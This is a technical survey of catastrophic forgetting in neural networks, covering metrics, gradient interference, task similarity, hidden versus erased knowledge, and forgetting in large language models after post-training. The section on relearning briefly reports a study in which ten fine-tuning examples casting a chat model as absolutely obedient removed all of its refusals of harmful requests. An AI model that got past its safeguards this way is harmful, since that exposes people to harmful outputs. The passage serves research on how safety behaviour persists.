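Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed what became the standard measures. A network learns T tasks in sequence, and after each one the researchers test it on all of them. R(i, j) is its accuracy on task j just after it has finished training on task i. Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks at the end:

ACC = (1/T) Σⱼ R(T, j), with j running from 1 to T

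Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the network learned it:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σⱼ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], with j running from 1 to T − 1

Suppose a network scores 90, 88 and 92 per cent on three tasks just after learning each one, and 60, 70 and 92 per cent at the end. Its final average accuracy is 74 per cent. Accuracy fell by 30 points on the first task and 18 on the second, so backward transfer, the average change on earlier tasks, is −24 points. A positive value would mean that learning later tasks had improved accuracy on earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato reserve the word "forgetting" for large negative values but don't say how large.

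Forgetting can also be measured as the drop from a task's best past score, as in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry et al., 2018). If training on the second task first raised the score on the first from 90 to 94 per cent, and that score then fell to 60, the loss would be 34 points rather than 30.

One of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments shows why a single measure isn't enough. They trained a small network on 20 tasks in sequence. In each task, the network learned to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a particular angle, using 1,000 examples. For comparison, they also trained the network on the examples from all tasks in shuffled order.

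| Passes over the data | Average accuracy, in sequence | Backward transfer | Average accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | −8 points | 83% |
| 2 | 49% | −25 points | 87% |
| 5 | 43% | −40 points | 89% |

The two measures together imply that the network averaged only about 61 per cent on each task just after learning it in a single pass, compared with 81 per cent after five passes. With one pass it had less to forget, which helps explain why a single pass looks almost harmless when judged by backward transfer alone. A network that learned nothing would have a backward transfer of about zero.

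### Full networks and outdated facts

A network's score on an old task can fall for reasons other than forgetting. The network may be too small to do all the tasks at once, however it is trained. Training the same network on all the tasks together tests for this. In the digit experiment, the network reached 89 per cent with shuffled training and 43 per cent with training in sequence, so it had plenty of capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check on a small language model with two million weights, which learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition on three-digit inputs, one task after another. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed completely. When the researchers mixed in examples of the earlier tasks that the model itself had generated, it kept all four skills without any extra weights.

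In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses answers that are still correct. Sometimes, though, a developer wants a model to drop an old answer because it is no longer correct. If a country elects a new president, further training should change the model's answer when someone asks who the president is. A test that uses the old answer key will count this change as an error and lower the model's backward transfer, just as damage would, so the key needs to be corrected before testing. In the two-weight network from the first section, a correction would be a new example with the same input as A, (1, 0), but the answer 0 instead of 1. No weights can produce both answers, so the network has to give up the old one to learn the new one.

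It is harder to say whether confusion between similar categories is forgetting. A network that has learned to recognise cats and then learns lynxes may label some cats as lynxes, as a person who has just heard of lynxes might. Accuracy-based measures count this as forgetting. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) objects that the network may have lost nothing it had learned about cats and only gained a plausible alternative.

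### What one step on a new task does to an old one

The damage happens one training step at a time, and a short calculation gives its size. Let L_A and L_B be the losses on tasks A and B, and let g_A and g_B be their gradients at the current weights w. A step on B moves the weights to w − ηg_B. If the step is small, the loss on A changes by its slope in each weight times the distance that weight moved, summed over all the weights:

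L_A(w − ηg_B) ≈ L_A(w) − η g_A · g_B

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, a step that helps B also lowers the loss on A; if it is negative, the step raises the loss on A; and if it is zero, the loss on A stays the same, at least to this approximation. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the positive case transfer and the negative case interference. The dot product does not depend on the order of the tasks, so if a step on B harms A, an equal step on A would harm B by roughly the same amount.

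The two-weight network can produce all three cases. Before it learns task A, which maps (1, 0) to 1, both weights are 0 and the gradient of A's loss is (−1, 0). The table shows how one step at a learning rate of 0.1 on each of several new examples affects A.

| New example | Its gradient | Dot product | Predicted change in A's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) → 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | −0.1 | −0.095 |
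| (0, 1) → 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) → −1 | (1, 1) | −1 | +0.1 | +0.105 |

For a network this simple, the dot product is the error on A times the error on B times the overlap of the two inputs, x_A · x_B. Examples with no active input in common can't affect each other. In deeper networks, overlap between patterns of activity in the hidden layers matters in much the same way, and French attributes catastrophic forgetting largely to this overlap. He also notes that reducing it makes the network generalise less well to new examples. Riemer and colleagues likewise note that sharing weights makes interference possible, but that without sharing, nothing learned on one task could help with another.

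*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) uses the sign of the dot product between gradients to explain which data streams cause forgetting. Streams that switch from one pair of digits to another, or from one group of airlines to another, produce conflicting gradients. In streams ordered by time, the gradients tend to agree or at least not to conflict.

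### Forgetting in the two-weight network

The first-order rule can miss forgetting when the network has fully learned task A. The error on A is then zero, so its gradient and the dot product with any other gradient are also zero, and the rule predicts no harm. Yet in the first section, one step at a learning rate of 0.5 on task B, which maps (1, 1) to 0, changed the weights from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and halved the output for A.

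The missing part is curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes as the weights move. If Δw is the change in the weights and H_A the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, a better approximation is:

L_A(w + Δw) ≈ L_A(w) + g_A · Δw + ½ Δwᵀ H_A Δw

In the example, A's loss has a curvature of 1 along the first weight and 0 along the second. Both weights move by −0.5, so the last term is ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125, which equals the new loss on A, ½(0.5 − 1)². *PLATE* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method, points out that well-trained models in general have a gradient close to zero on old tasks, so for small updates curvature determines most of the forgetting.

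With smaller steps, the first-order rule applies again. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step on B moves the weights to (0.9, −0.1) and raises A's loss to 0.005, purely through curvature. A's gradient is now (−0.1, 0) and B's is (0.8, 0.8), so their dot product is −0.08. The second step therefore adds 0.008 to A's loss through the slope and another 0.0032 through curvature. More steps bring the weights closer to (0.5, −0.5), so small steps alone don't prevent the damage to A.

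The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks, but training on B alone could not reach them from (1, 0). B's gradient always points along its input, (1, 1), so every step moves both weights by the same amount. Reaching the shared solution requires changing only the second weight, and nothing in B's data indicates that the first should stay the same.

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, argue that a change in weights of a given size causes less forgetting when the first task's minimum is flatter, meaning that the loss has lower curvature there. Their bound becomes unreliable when the weights move far, because it relies on a quadratic approximation that then fails. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) finds a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting across networks of different sizes, without requiring the weights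 to stay close to their earlier values. This correlation doesn't establish that curvature still causes the forgetting when the weights move far.

### How similar tasks affect each other

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study how the similarity between tasks affects interference in linear models, of which the two-weight network is the smallest interesting example. They train on each task until its error is zero, and assume that some setting of the weights solves all the tasks at once. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) note in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* that this assumption excludes tasks that contradict each other, where forgetting would be an advantage.

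In such a model, gradient descent ends at the nearest weights that solve the new task. In the plane of the two weights, the solutions to A form the line w₁ = 1, and the solutions to B form the line w₁ + w₂ = 0. Learning B moves the weights from (1, 0) perpendicularly onto B's line at (0.5, −0.5), which no longer solves A. The two lines cross at (1, −1), which solves both tasks. How much learning B damages A depends on the angle between the lines, which is also the angle between the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), here 45 degrees.

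If the angle is 0, the new task has the same solutions as the old one, so nothing changes. If it is 90 degrees, the path to the new solution runs along the old task's line of solutions, so nothing is forgotten. Evron and colleagues proved that these are the only angles at which two tasks never cause forgetting, whatever the correct answers are. Larger tasks have several angles between them, and each must be 0 or 90 degrees to guarantee no forgetting.

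If training keeps alternating between A and B, each time until the error on the current task is zero, the network forgets less of A each round. After successive turns on B, the output for A is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, so the error halves every round. For an angle θ, the squared error on A after n rounds is (cos²θ)²ⁿ⁻¹ sin²θ, if learning A for the first time left the weights at a distance of 1 from the joint solution, as it does here.

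| Angle between the tasks | Squared error on A after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| 80° | 0.029 | practically 0 |

Tasks at an intermediate angle cause by far the most forgetting after one round, but nearly identical tasks cause the most after ten. Two lines that meet at a narrow angle are close together, so each switch between tasks does little damage but also brings the weights only slightly closer to the crossing point. Earlier theorists had concluded that similar tasks are riskier. Evron and colleagues attribute that conclusion to a loose bound and find that it holds only after several repetitions.

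A chain of similar tasks can cause more forgetting than any single switch between tasks. For example, the two-weight network could learn 91 tasks in order, with inputs of length 1 that turn by one degree at a time from 0 to 90 degrees. Each switch does almost no harm by itself, but it moves the weights a little further around the joint solution while barely bringing them closer to it. After the last task, the error on the first is 0.99, whereas switching directly from the first task to the last would have left no error. Evron and colleagues use the same principle in their worst case, where most of the tasks are close to the first and the last is almost at a right angle to them. As the number of tasks grows, the average error approaches the maximum possible.

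Angles between inputs don't describe networks whose hidden layers change what they detect. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) studied such networks in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*. A single "student" network learned to match the answers of two fixed "teacher" networks, one for each task. When the task switched, the student kept its input weights, which determine the features it detects, and got a new set of output weights. Each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, so the student had room for both tasks. The paper measured forgetting as the rise in error on the first task after the switch.

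Forgetting was greatest when the teachers' features were moderately similar, as Ramasesh and colleagues had found in 2020 with networks that classify photographs. With unrelated teachers, the student's performance on the first task held for a while before declining. With identical teachers, its error rose quickly at first and then settled at a low level. Lee and colleagues suspect that the student can use a separate hidden unit for each of two unrelated teachers, but has trouble separating teachers that are partly alike. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) tracks individual features inside networks and reaches a compatible explanation, that tasks do the most damage when they share features but require them in slightly different forms. This damage gets much worse in deeper networks.

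Tasks can also resemble each other in how they use features. Sorting digits into odd and even needs much the same features as sorting them into low and high, but combines them differently. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features, though the final step could be the same. Lee and colleagues varied these two kinds of similarity separately in very wide networks. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two were about equal. Complete overlap left the least forgetting in the long run, but unrelated features with identical output weights kept the temporary peak in forgetting lowest.

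Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate similarity. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2013 study in which the effect of similarity depended on the type of unit in the network. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting of the first task rose as the last task shared fewer categories with it. But four other tasks came in between, so the network had probably already forgotten some of the first task, and a similar final task may have restored part of what was lost. The same paper reports less forgetting when two similar tasks come close together in the sequence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a similar task helps most when it comes late, as a reminder. These experiments also measure similarity differently, as an angle between inputs, an overlap of features or a number of shared categories.

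### Task order and repetition

Evron and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic only if, for a given order of tasks, its worst case does not shrink to zero as training continues. By that definition, forgetting in linear models can be catastrophic when the order is arbitrary, but not when the tasks repeat in a fixed cycle or come in random order. For random order, their 2022 upper bound on expected forgetting after k rounds of learning was proportional to d/k, where d is the number of weights. That bound is of little use for networks with billions of weights.

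The 2025 paper removed the dependence on size, but with a slower rate of 1/k^¼. It also showed that random order prevents catastrophic forgetting in long sequences even if no task repeats. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) argues that random orders are a reasonable model of many real sequences, because usually nobody has arranged the tasks to do harm. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Schliserman and Koren (2026) prove a rate of 1/k, and credit Dereziński and Dong with proving it shortly before by a different method. No proof can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, since forgetting does fall that slowly for some collections of tasks. At the new rate, cutting the limit on forgetting to a tenth takes 10 times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many at the old rate.

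These guarantees apply to linear models, and to deep networks only when their weights change so little that they behave almost like linear models. They also require a long, well-mixed sequence of tasks, so they don't cover fine-tuning a chatbot once on legal documents, which is a sequence of two very unequal tasks in a fixed order.

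## Whether forgotten behaviour is erased or only out of reach

A lower score on an old task can have three causes. Later training may have removed the information from the weights. The weights may still hold it, but the last layers no longer turn it into the right output. Or the whole computation may still work, but the network treats the prompt as part of another task.

An image network scores each picture for every category and names the category with the highest score. It gives a photograph of a cat 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The network then trains on lorries alone, which adds 5 to the "lorry" score of every picture. The cat photograph now scores 3, 1 and 5, so the network calls it a lorry, and accuracy on cats and dogs falls to zero. But "cat" still scores 2 more than "dog", and subtracting 5 from the "lorry" score would restore every old answer. If training had instead changed the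 "cat" and "dog" scores to 2 each, no adjustment of the outputs could tell this cat from a dog. A language model that trains only on translation may translate a question it used to answer, even though it may still be able to answer it. If rewording the question brings the answer back, training had not erased it.

Researchers have four tests for telling these states apart. A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train on a network's internal activations while the network itself stays frozen. Retraining only the output layer does much the same with the activations that feed that layer. Changing the prompt leaves every weight alone. The relearning test counts how much training brings the skill back, and compares this with a network that never had it. In clear cases, the results should look like this:

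| Test | Information gone | Output layers no longer use it | Prompt handled as another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| New output layer | fails | succeeds | usually succeeds |
| Changed prompt | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Relearning | no faster than a newcomer | faster | faster |

### Probes and the later layers of image networks

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained three types of image network on five categories of small photographs and then on five others, with a separate output layer for each set. Afterwards they trained a linear probe to recognise the first five categories from activations throughout the network.

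| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| After the second task | 48% | 59% | 59% |
| Linear probe after the second task | 80% | 76% | 79% |
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 45% | 42% | 54% |

The last row is a control that applies the probe to an untrained network. These networks have far more activations than a picture has pixels, so a probe might separate the categories even if the weights were random. The probe separated them poorly in the control, so the recovery depends on something the trained networks had learned. However, an untrained network also lacks whatever the second task taught, so some of the features that helped the probe may have come from the second task instead of surviving from the first.

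The damage was concentrated in the layers nearest the output. Activations in the early layers hardly changed during the second task, and freezing the earliest layers barely affected how well the network learned that task. When the researchers restored the last layers to their values from the end of the first task, accuracy on the first task rose sharply, while restoring the early layers did much less. The probes also relied more on early layers after forgetting than before.

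*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) defines representation forgetting as the change in the best linear probe's accuracy on an old task after new training. On standard benchmarks, networks trained without any protection against forgetting often lost little by this measure. They sometimes did about as well as networks trained with it, especially in long task sequences.

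### Retraining only the output layer

In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to language models that learned to sort sentences by topic, intent or the relation they express, one group of labels after another. They then retrained only the output layer before testing each task. The gain shows how much of the drop in performance came from a mismatch between the output layer and the rest of the network.

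With plain fine-tuning, average accuracy after the last task was 11.1 per cent. Retraining the output layer raised it to 74.7 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent for models trained on all the tasks together. Retraining the layer therefore closed about 75 per cent of the gap. For three methods that use replay or copy another model's outputs, it closed 96 to 99 per cent of the gap.

The average for plain fine-tuning hides a large difference between data sets. Almost nothing was still missing on TACRED, a set of sentences labelled by relation, but about 44 points were still missing on FewRel, another set of the same kind. Even on FewRel, the missing behaviour was not necessarily erased. The output layer uses only the last hidden activations, and earlier layers may hold more information, as they did in the image networks.

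The test can also overstate what a model remembers, since a retrained output layer may learn the task from the new examples. Kim and colleagues also retrained the output layer on each model just before it first trained on a task. Training the whole model then added 71 to 76 points on average, depending on the method, so a new output layer was not usually enough on its own. But for one small model on TACRED, training the whole model added only 4.9 points. In that case, a high score after later tasks is almost no evidence of memory, because the model would have scored nearly as well without ever learning the task.

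Probes can also hide damage by compensating for activations that have shifted or moved closer together. Kim and colleagues therefore also measured how well the activations of different categories separate without a trained classifier, for instance by clustering them. This measure showed less damage than the severe loss at the output, but more than the near-zero loss measured with probes. Their results support the distinction between missing and unused information, though most of their models had some of each.

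### Spurious forgetting

Facts about invented people allow a cleaner test, because one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 such people and then taught it to answer questions about them, in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. When they trained the model on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to around 10 within 150 steps.

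The researchers then briefly retrained the damaged model on questions about half of the original people, and it answered almost all questions about the other half correctly. When they did the same with the model from the end of training on the new people, it still answered 96 per cent correctly. The retraining examples did not contain the tested answers, so the model must have kept them. The difference in scoring cannot explain the recovery, because an answer counted as recovered only if all of it was right, whereas the drop to 10 per cent was measured on the first token alone.

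Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. A product would fit their results better, since knowledge without alignment contributed almost nothing to performance in the test.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mechanism for it. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as employer, they drew group A's answers from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other half. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of the facts about A fell to 12 per cent. Yet for 86 per cent of those facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half. As in the example of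 the cat and the lorry, the new answers now ranked above the old ones, but the old ones had mostly kept their order.

More surprisingly, recall of A then partly returned while the model trained only on the new people. In a second version of the model, with the feedforward layers that most language models have, recall fell from nearly 100 per cent to 53, climbed back to 93, and then slowly declined to 75.

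The explanation starts from the same overlap between inputs that causes interference in the two-weight network. All questions about employers are partly alike, so each training step on a new person also shifts the activations for the old people. In the smallest model that reproduces the effect, any two questions overlap by about 0.5, and there are 128 new facts. The shared part of the errors on the new facts enters the activations of every fact, old or new, with a weight of 0.5, while the error on a single new fact enters that fact's own activations with a weight of only 1/128. The network therefore first learns what the new facts share, which is that the answer lies in B's half, and this pushes all the old facts towards that half too.

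The push later weakens because of normalisation, which rescales each set of activations to a fixed length. A large shared part leaves little room for the part that identifies a particular fact. This helps early in training, when the individual parts for the new people still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, the shared part interferes with them, so gradient descent shrinks it and the old answers return. When the researchers removed normalisation from the smallest model, recall never recovered.

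They tested this account by splitting the change in an old fact's answer scores since the start of the new training into two parts:

z(t) − z(0) = c(t) + v(t)

z(t) is the list of scores after t steps, c(t) is the average change over all the A facts about the same attribute, and v(t) is the remaining change for this particular fact. Subtracting c(t) raised recall at the lowest point from 53 to 99 per cent in the second version of the model. v(t) kept growing and caused the slow final decline. This part of the forgetting did not reverse, so by the end the model had both hidden and eroded facts.

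Retraining on a few old facts mostly restores access to hidden facts rather than reversing erosion. When Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into the smallest model's training, the lowest recall of the other old facts rose from 17 to 50 per cent, but their final recall rose only from 54 to 62 per cent. This suggests that Zheng and colleagues' model, which scored 96 per cent after retraining on facts about other people, had undergone little erosion.

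The effect also appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers tracked 422 facts the model could recall while training it on new ones. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were the makers of real products, recall collapsed and never recovered. A product's name gives some indication of what kind of company makes it, so the shared push stayed useful and training never reversed it. But when the researchers subtracted the largest pattern of change from each weight matrix, most of the old facts returned in both cases. Subtracting a random pattern of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the facts were still in the weights, because the correction used no examples of them. However, it comes from only one pretrained model, and Palit and colleagues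 expect recovery without such a correction to be weaker on real data.

The language studies do not confirm that the damage starts in the later layers. Zheng and colleagues found that the bottom layers and the input embedding, which turns tokens into numbers, were most important for task alignment. Freezing the bottom layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 per cent. In Palit and colleagues' transformer, however, restoring the input embedding removed only 2 per cent of the shared shift, while restoring attention's output weights removed 84 per cent. Where the damage occurs seems to depend on the task and the network.

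### Answers in another form

A model can also lose points by giving correct answers in a form that the test does not accept. Suppose it answers 40 per cent of problems correctly in form A and 20 per cent in form B, and after further training these figures are 10 and 50. Its score on a test that accepts only form A falls by 30 points, though it still answers 60 per cent of the problems correctly.

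In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized language model, on the same problems written in two incompatible conventions, varying the order of the examples. Across twelve training runs, accuracy summed over the two conventions stayed within 9.7 per cent, while the share of correct answers that used one of the conventions ranged from 0.04 to 0.87. When the learning rate fell towards zero during training, that share was 0.87 if all the examples of one convention came first, but between 0.41 and 0.49 if the two alternated or were mixed. Marking the convention in the prompt almost eliminated the effect of order.

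This supports treating the third state as separate, because the later data changed the model's default answer and left its ability to solve the problems mostly unchanged. But Chen studied competing answers to the same problems, which is narrower than forgetting in general. A 2024 study by Suhas Kotha and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Palit and colleagues cite it for the finding that a different prompt can restore abilities a language model seemed to have lost.

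### Wrappers over old skills

Fine-tuning may hide a skill by adding very little to the network. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, call such an addition a "wrapper". One of their small transformers learned in pretraining to count the a's in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count the b's, often on strings with exactly one more b than a. The model could get the right answer on these strings by counting the a's as before and adding one.

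Fine-tuning appears to have left the model's ability to count a's largely intact, even though the model stopped using it. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the model failed at counting a's, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the skill and made the model worse at counting b's. Deleting neurons cannot teach a network to count, so the ability must have survived. Linear probes could also still recover the number of a's.

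The wrapper finding has limits that the phrase "thin wrapper" tends to hide. It was clearest when the learning rate was a hundredth of the average in pretraining. At a tenth, when the model had seen very few b questions in pretraining, the probes did find a decline in the old skill. Jain and colleagues also chose simple tasks in which the old skill offered a shortcut to the new one. Fine-tuning on a task with no such shortcut may change more. (Comparisons of circuits before and after fine-tuning can test this more directly.)

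### If ten examples bring a skill back

Zheng and colleagues report that the chat model LLaMa-2-7B-Chat at first refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent, it refused none. Training on ten refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99 per cent.

The model may not have retained the ability to refuse, because ten refusals might be enough to teach any fluent model to do so. Testing on different examples settled this question for the invented people, but it doesn't here, because refusing is a general rule that carries over from one request to the next. The deciding control is a model with the same training except that it never had the skill. If that model needs 1,000 examples to learn to refuse, the first one retained a great deal. If it also needs only ten, the first model's fast relearning is not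 evidence that it retained anything.

Psychologists have long measured memory by such savings in relearning. As a formula:

savings = 1 − (training needed after forgetting ÷ training needed by a newcomer)

In the letter-counting experiment, the models that had seen few b questions in pretraining needed about 3,000 steps to count a perfectly again. Models that had only ever learned to count b needed at least 4,500, so the saving was about a third. Models that had seen many b questions in pretraining needed only 100 to 1,000 steps, a saving of roughly 80 to 98 per cent.

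Jain and colleagues ran the same control on models that write children's stories. They pretrained some models on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They pretrained a control model without any such stories. They then trained all the models to write twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model, for the two fine-tuned models that started level with the control.

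| Model | At the start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned twists, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Unlearned twists, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Four other fine-tuned models were still writing twists in 31 to 69 per cent of their stories at the start, so their high scores at 30 steps are weaker evidence of relearning. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from very few stories. The fine-tuned models' lead over the control at 30 steps may be only a few stories, but it is larger at 300 steps, and they also reached a lower loss than the control ever did. By 3,000 steps, it is no longer possible to tell from the percentages which models had learned twists before. A relearning test therefore has to compare the models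 early, before the control catches up.

For a large language model, the control takes a lot of compute because it requires repeating pretraining without the skill. Facts are easier to test because researchers can retrain the model on some forgotten facts and test it on others. If a general skill such as refusing or programming returns after ten examples, it is easy to restore, which is often what a developer needs to know, but this doesn't show that the skill was there all along.

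## How much large language models forget and what governs it

Researchers disagree about how much large language models forget. Papers on continual learning often report severe losses after further training, but *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses in models that people actually use. The study compared almost 30 open models with the versions developers had started from, on 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 subdivisions.

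A question counted as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a stage of training and wrongly afterwards, and as gained in the opposite case. "Moderate" forgetting means the model forgot 10 to 20 per cent of the questions, "low" means less and "high" means more.

| Stage of training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Little |
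| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, worst for culture and knowledge | Moderate, mostly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture | Much in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Little, except in mathematics |
| The same, with much data | Mixed | Mixed |

### Why the estimates differ

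Continual-learning experiments usually train a model on narrow data sets one after another, while developers who want a useful product train on broad mixtures. This difference seems to affect forgetting a great deal. The OpenThinker models, trained on a mix of subjects, showed low to moderate forgetting, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on narrower data, consistently showed high forgetting. Developers also test their models before releasing them, so a training recipe that caused heavy forgetting would probably not have become popular.

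The amount of forgetting measured also depends on the baseline. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent on a task before any training on it, 90 per cent just after, and 60 per cent once it has learned other tasks. Continual-learning papers usually measure from the peak and would report a loss of 30 points, although the model is still 20 points above its original score. Harmon and colleagues compare each model with its starting point, which in some cases is a base model that has trouble following instructions. Such a model may fail questions even when it has learned the answers, and forgetting those answers later would not lower its score.

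The metric pulls in the other direction. If a model loses 12 per cent of its answers and gains another 12 per cent, its average score stays the same, but Harmon and colleagues count 12 per cent as forgotten. They then subtract the losses they expect from lucky guesses. On a test with k options per question, with accuracy a before training and b after it, the expected loss is:

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

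A model guessing among four options makes, on average, three wrong guesses for every lucky one. If it scores 70 per cent, the 30 per cent it gets wrong therefore implies that another 10 per cent were lucky guesses. If it also scores 70 per cent after training, then by the correction formula 30 per cent of those lucky answers should turn wrong, which is 3 per cent of all questions. Subtracting this reduces the measured forgetting from 12 per cent to 9 per cent.

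This correction is probably too small, because it assumes that the questions the model guessed at are no harder than the rest. On a four-option test, a model that knows 60 per cent of the answers and guesses the others would score 70 per cent on average. If it took the test twice with no training in between, an average of 7.5 per cent of its answers would change from right to wrong (40 per cent × ¼ × ¾). The low figures in the table may therefore still be too high.

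Some of the disagreement is only about what to call a given amount of forgetting. In their summary of earlier work, Harmon and colleagues list a study by Luo and colleagues as finding high forgetting, with a drop of about 10 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But on the scale Harmon and colleagues use for their own results, a 10 per cent loss is on the border between low and moderate.

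Some of what Harmon and colleagues count as forgetting is again correct answers in the wrong form, rather than lost knowledge. A model specialised in programming might answer a question about a US president and then add code, which makes the answer hard for software to extract. The OpenCodeReasoner models sometimes refused to answer with a letter when the options were numbers. Harmon and colleagues used another language model as a judge to reduce this problem.

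### Model size and pretraining

McRae and Hetherington found that small networks no longer forgot catastrophically once they had some prior training. In a 2022 paper, Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer reported that modern networks forgot less as they grew larger and were pretrained on more data. Large pretrained models could therefore be expected to forget less.

Later evidence on size is mixed. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot somewhat less at most stages. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found no such advantage in *RL's Razor*, where they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on chemistry questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but none of the three could reach high accuracy in chemistry without losing a substantial part of them, and the trade-off was the same at every size.

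*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also gives no sign that larger models forget less after narrow fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning on one of three tasks, a Llama model with 1 billion weights lost an average of 26 points on other tasks, and one with 8 billion lost 34. Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights each lost an average of about 16 points. The larger models were trained with a much lower learning rate, which would normally reduce forgetting, but the comparison doesn't control for how much each model improved on the new task.

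Researchers disagree about what the older studies found. Shenfeld and colleagues cite the study by Luo and colleagues as evidence that larger models forget less, while Harmon and colleagues cite it as evidence that they forget more. Such studies are hard to compare partly because larger models start with higher scores and so have more points to lose. A model that falls from 80 to 60 per cent loses twice as many points as one that falls from 40 to 30, but both lose a quarter of their score.

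None of these studies tested the largest commercial models, and the benefit of size in Harmon and colleagues' results could come partly from better training recipes. Forgetting seems to depend less on a model's size than on what it trains on and how much that training changes it.

### KL divergence

To say how far training has moved a model, researchers compare its output probabilities before and after. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

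KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

Here p and q are probability distributions over the same possible outputs y. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat.

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent. After training, it gives each answer half the time. With p as the old distribution and q as the new one, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), which is 0.19. If training had instead cut "yes" to 1 per cent, the divergence would be 3.19.

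KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With p as the new distribution and q as the old one, the two orders give 0.22 and 1.54. KL(old‖new) weights each output by its old probability, so it rises steeply when training nearly rules out an answer the model used to give. KL(new‖old) rises steeply when the model starts giving answers it almost never gave before.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning cause the same amount of forgetting when they teach a new task equally well. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot model's forgetting on opening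 and closing drawers.

For reinforcement learning they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the others. The only feedback was whether an answer was correct. For supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and chemistry, the model learned from correct solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs, since one badly chosen learning rate could otherwise decide the result.

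Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task and hardly changed the old scores, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered the old scores as it raised the new ones, most sharply in mathematics.

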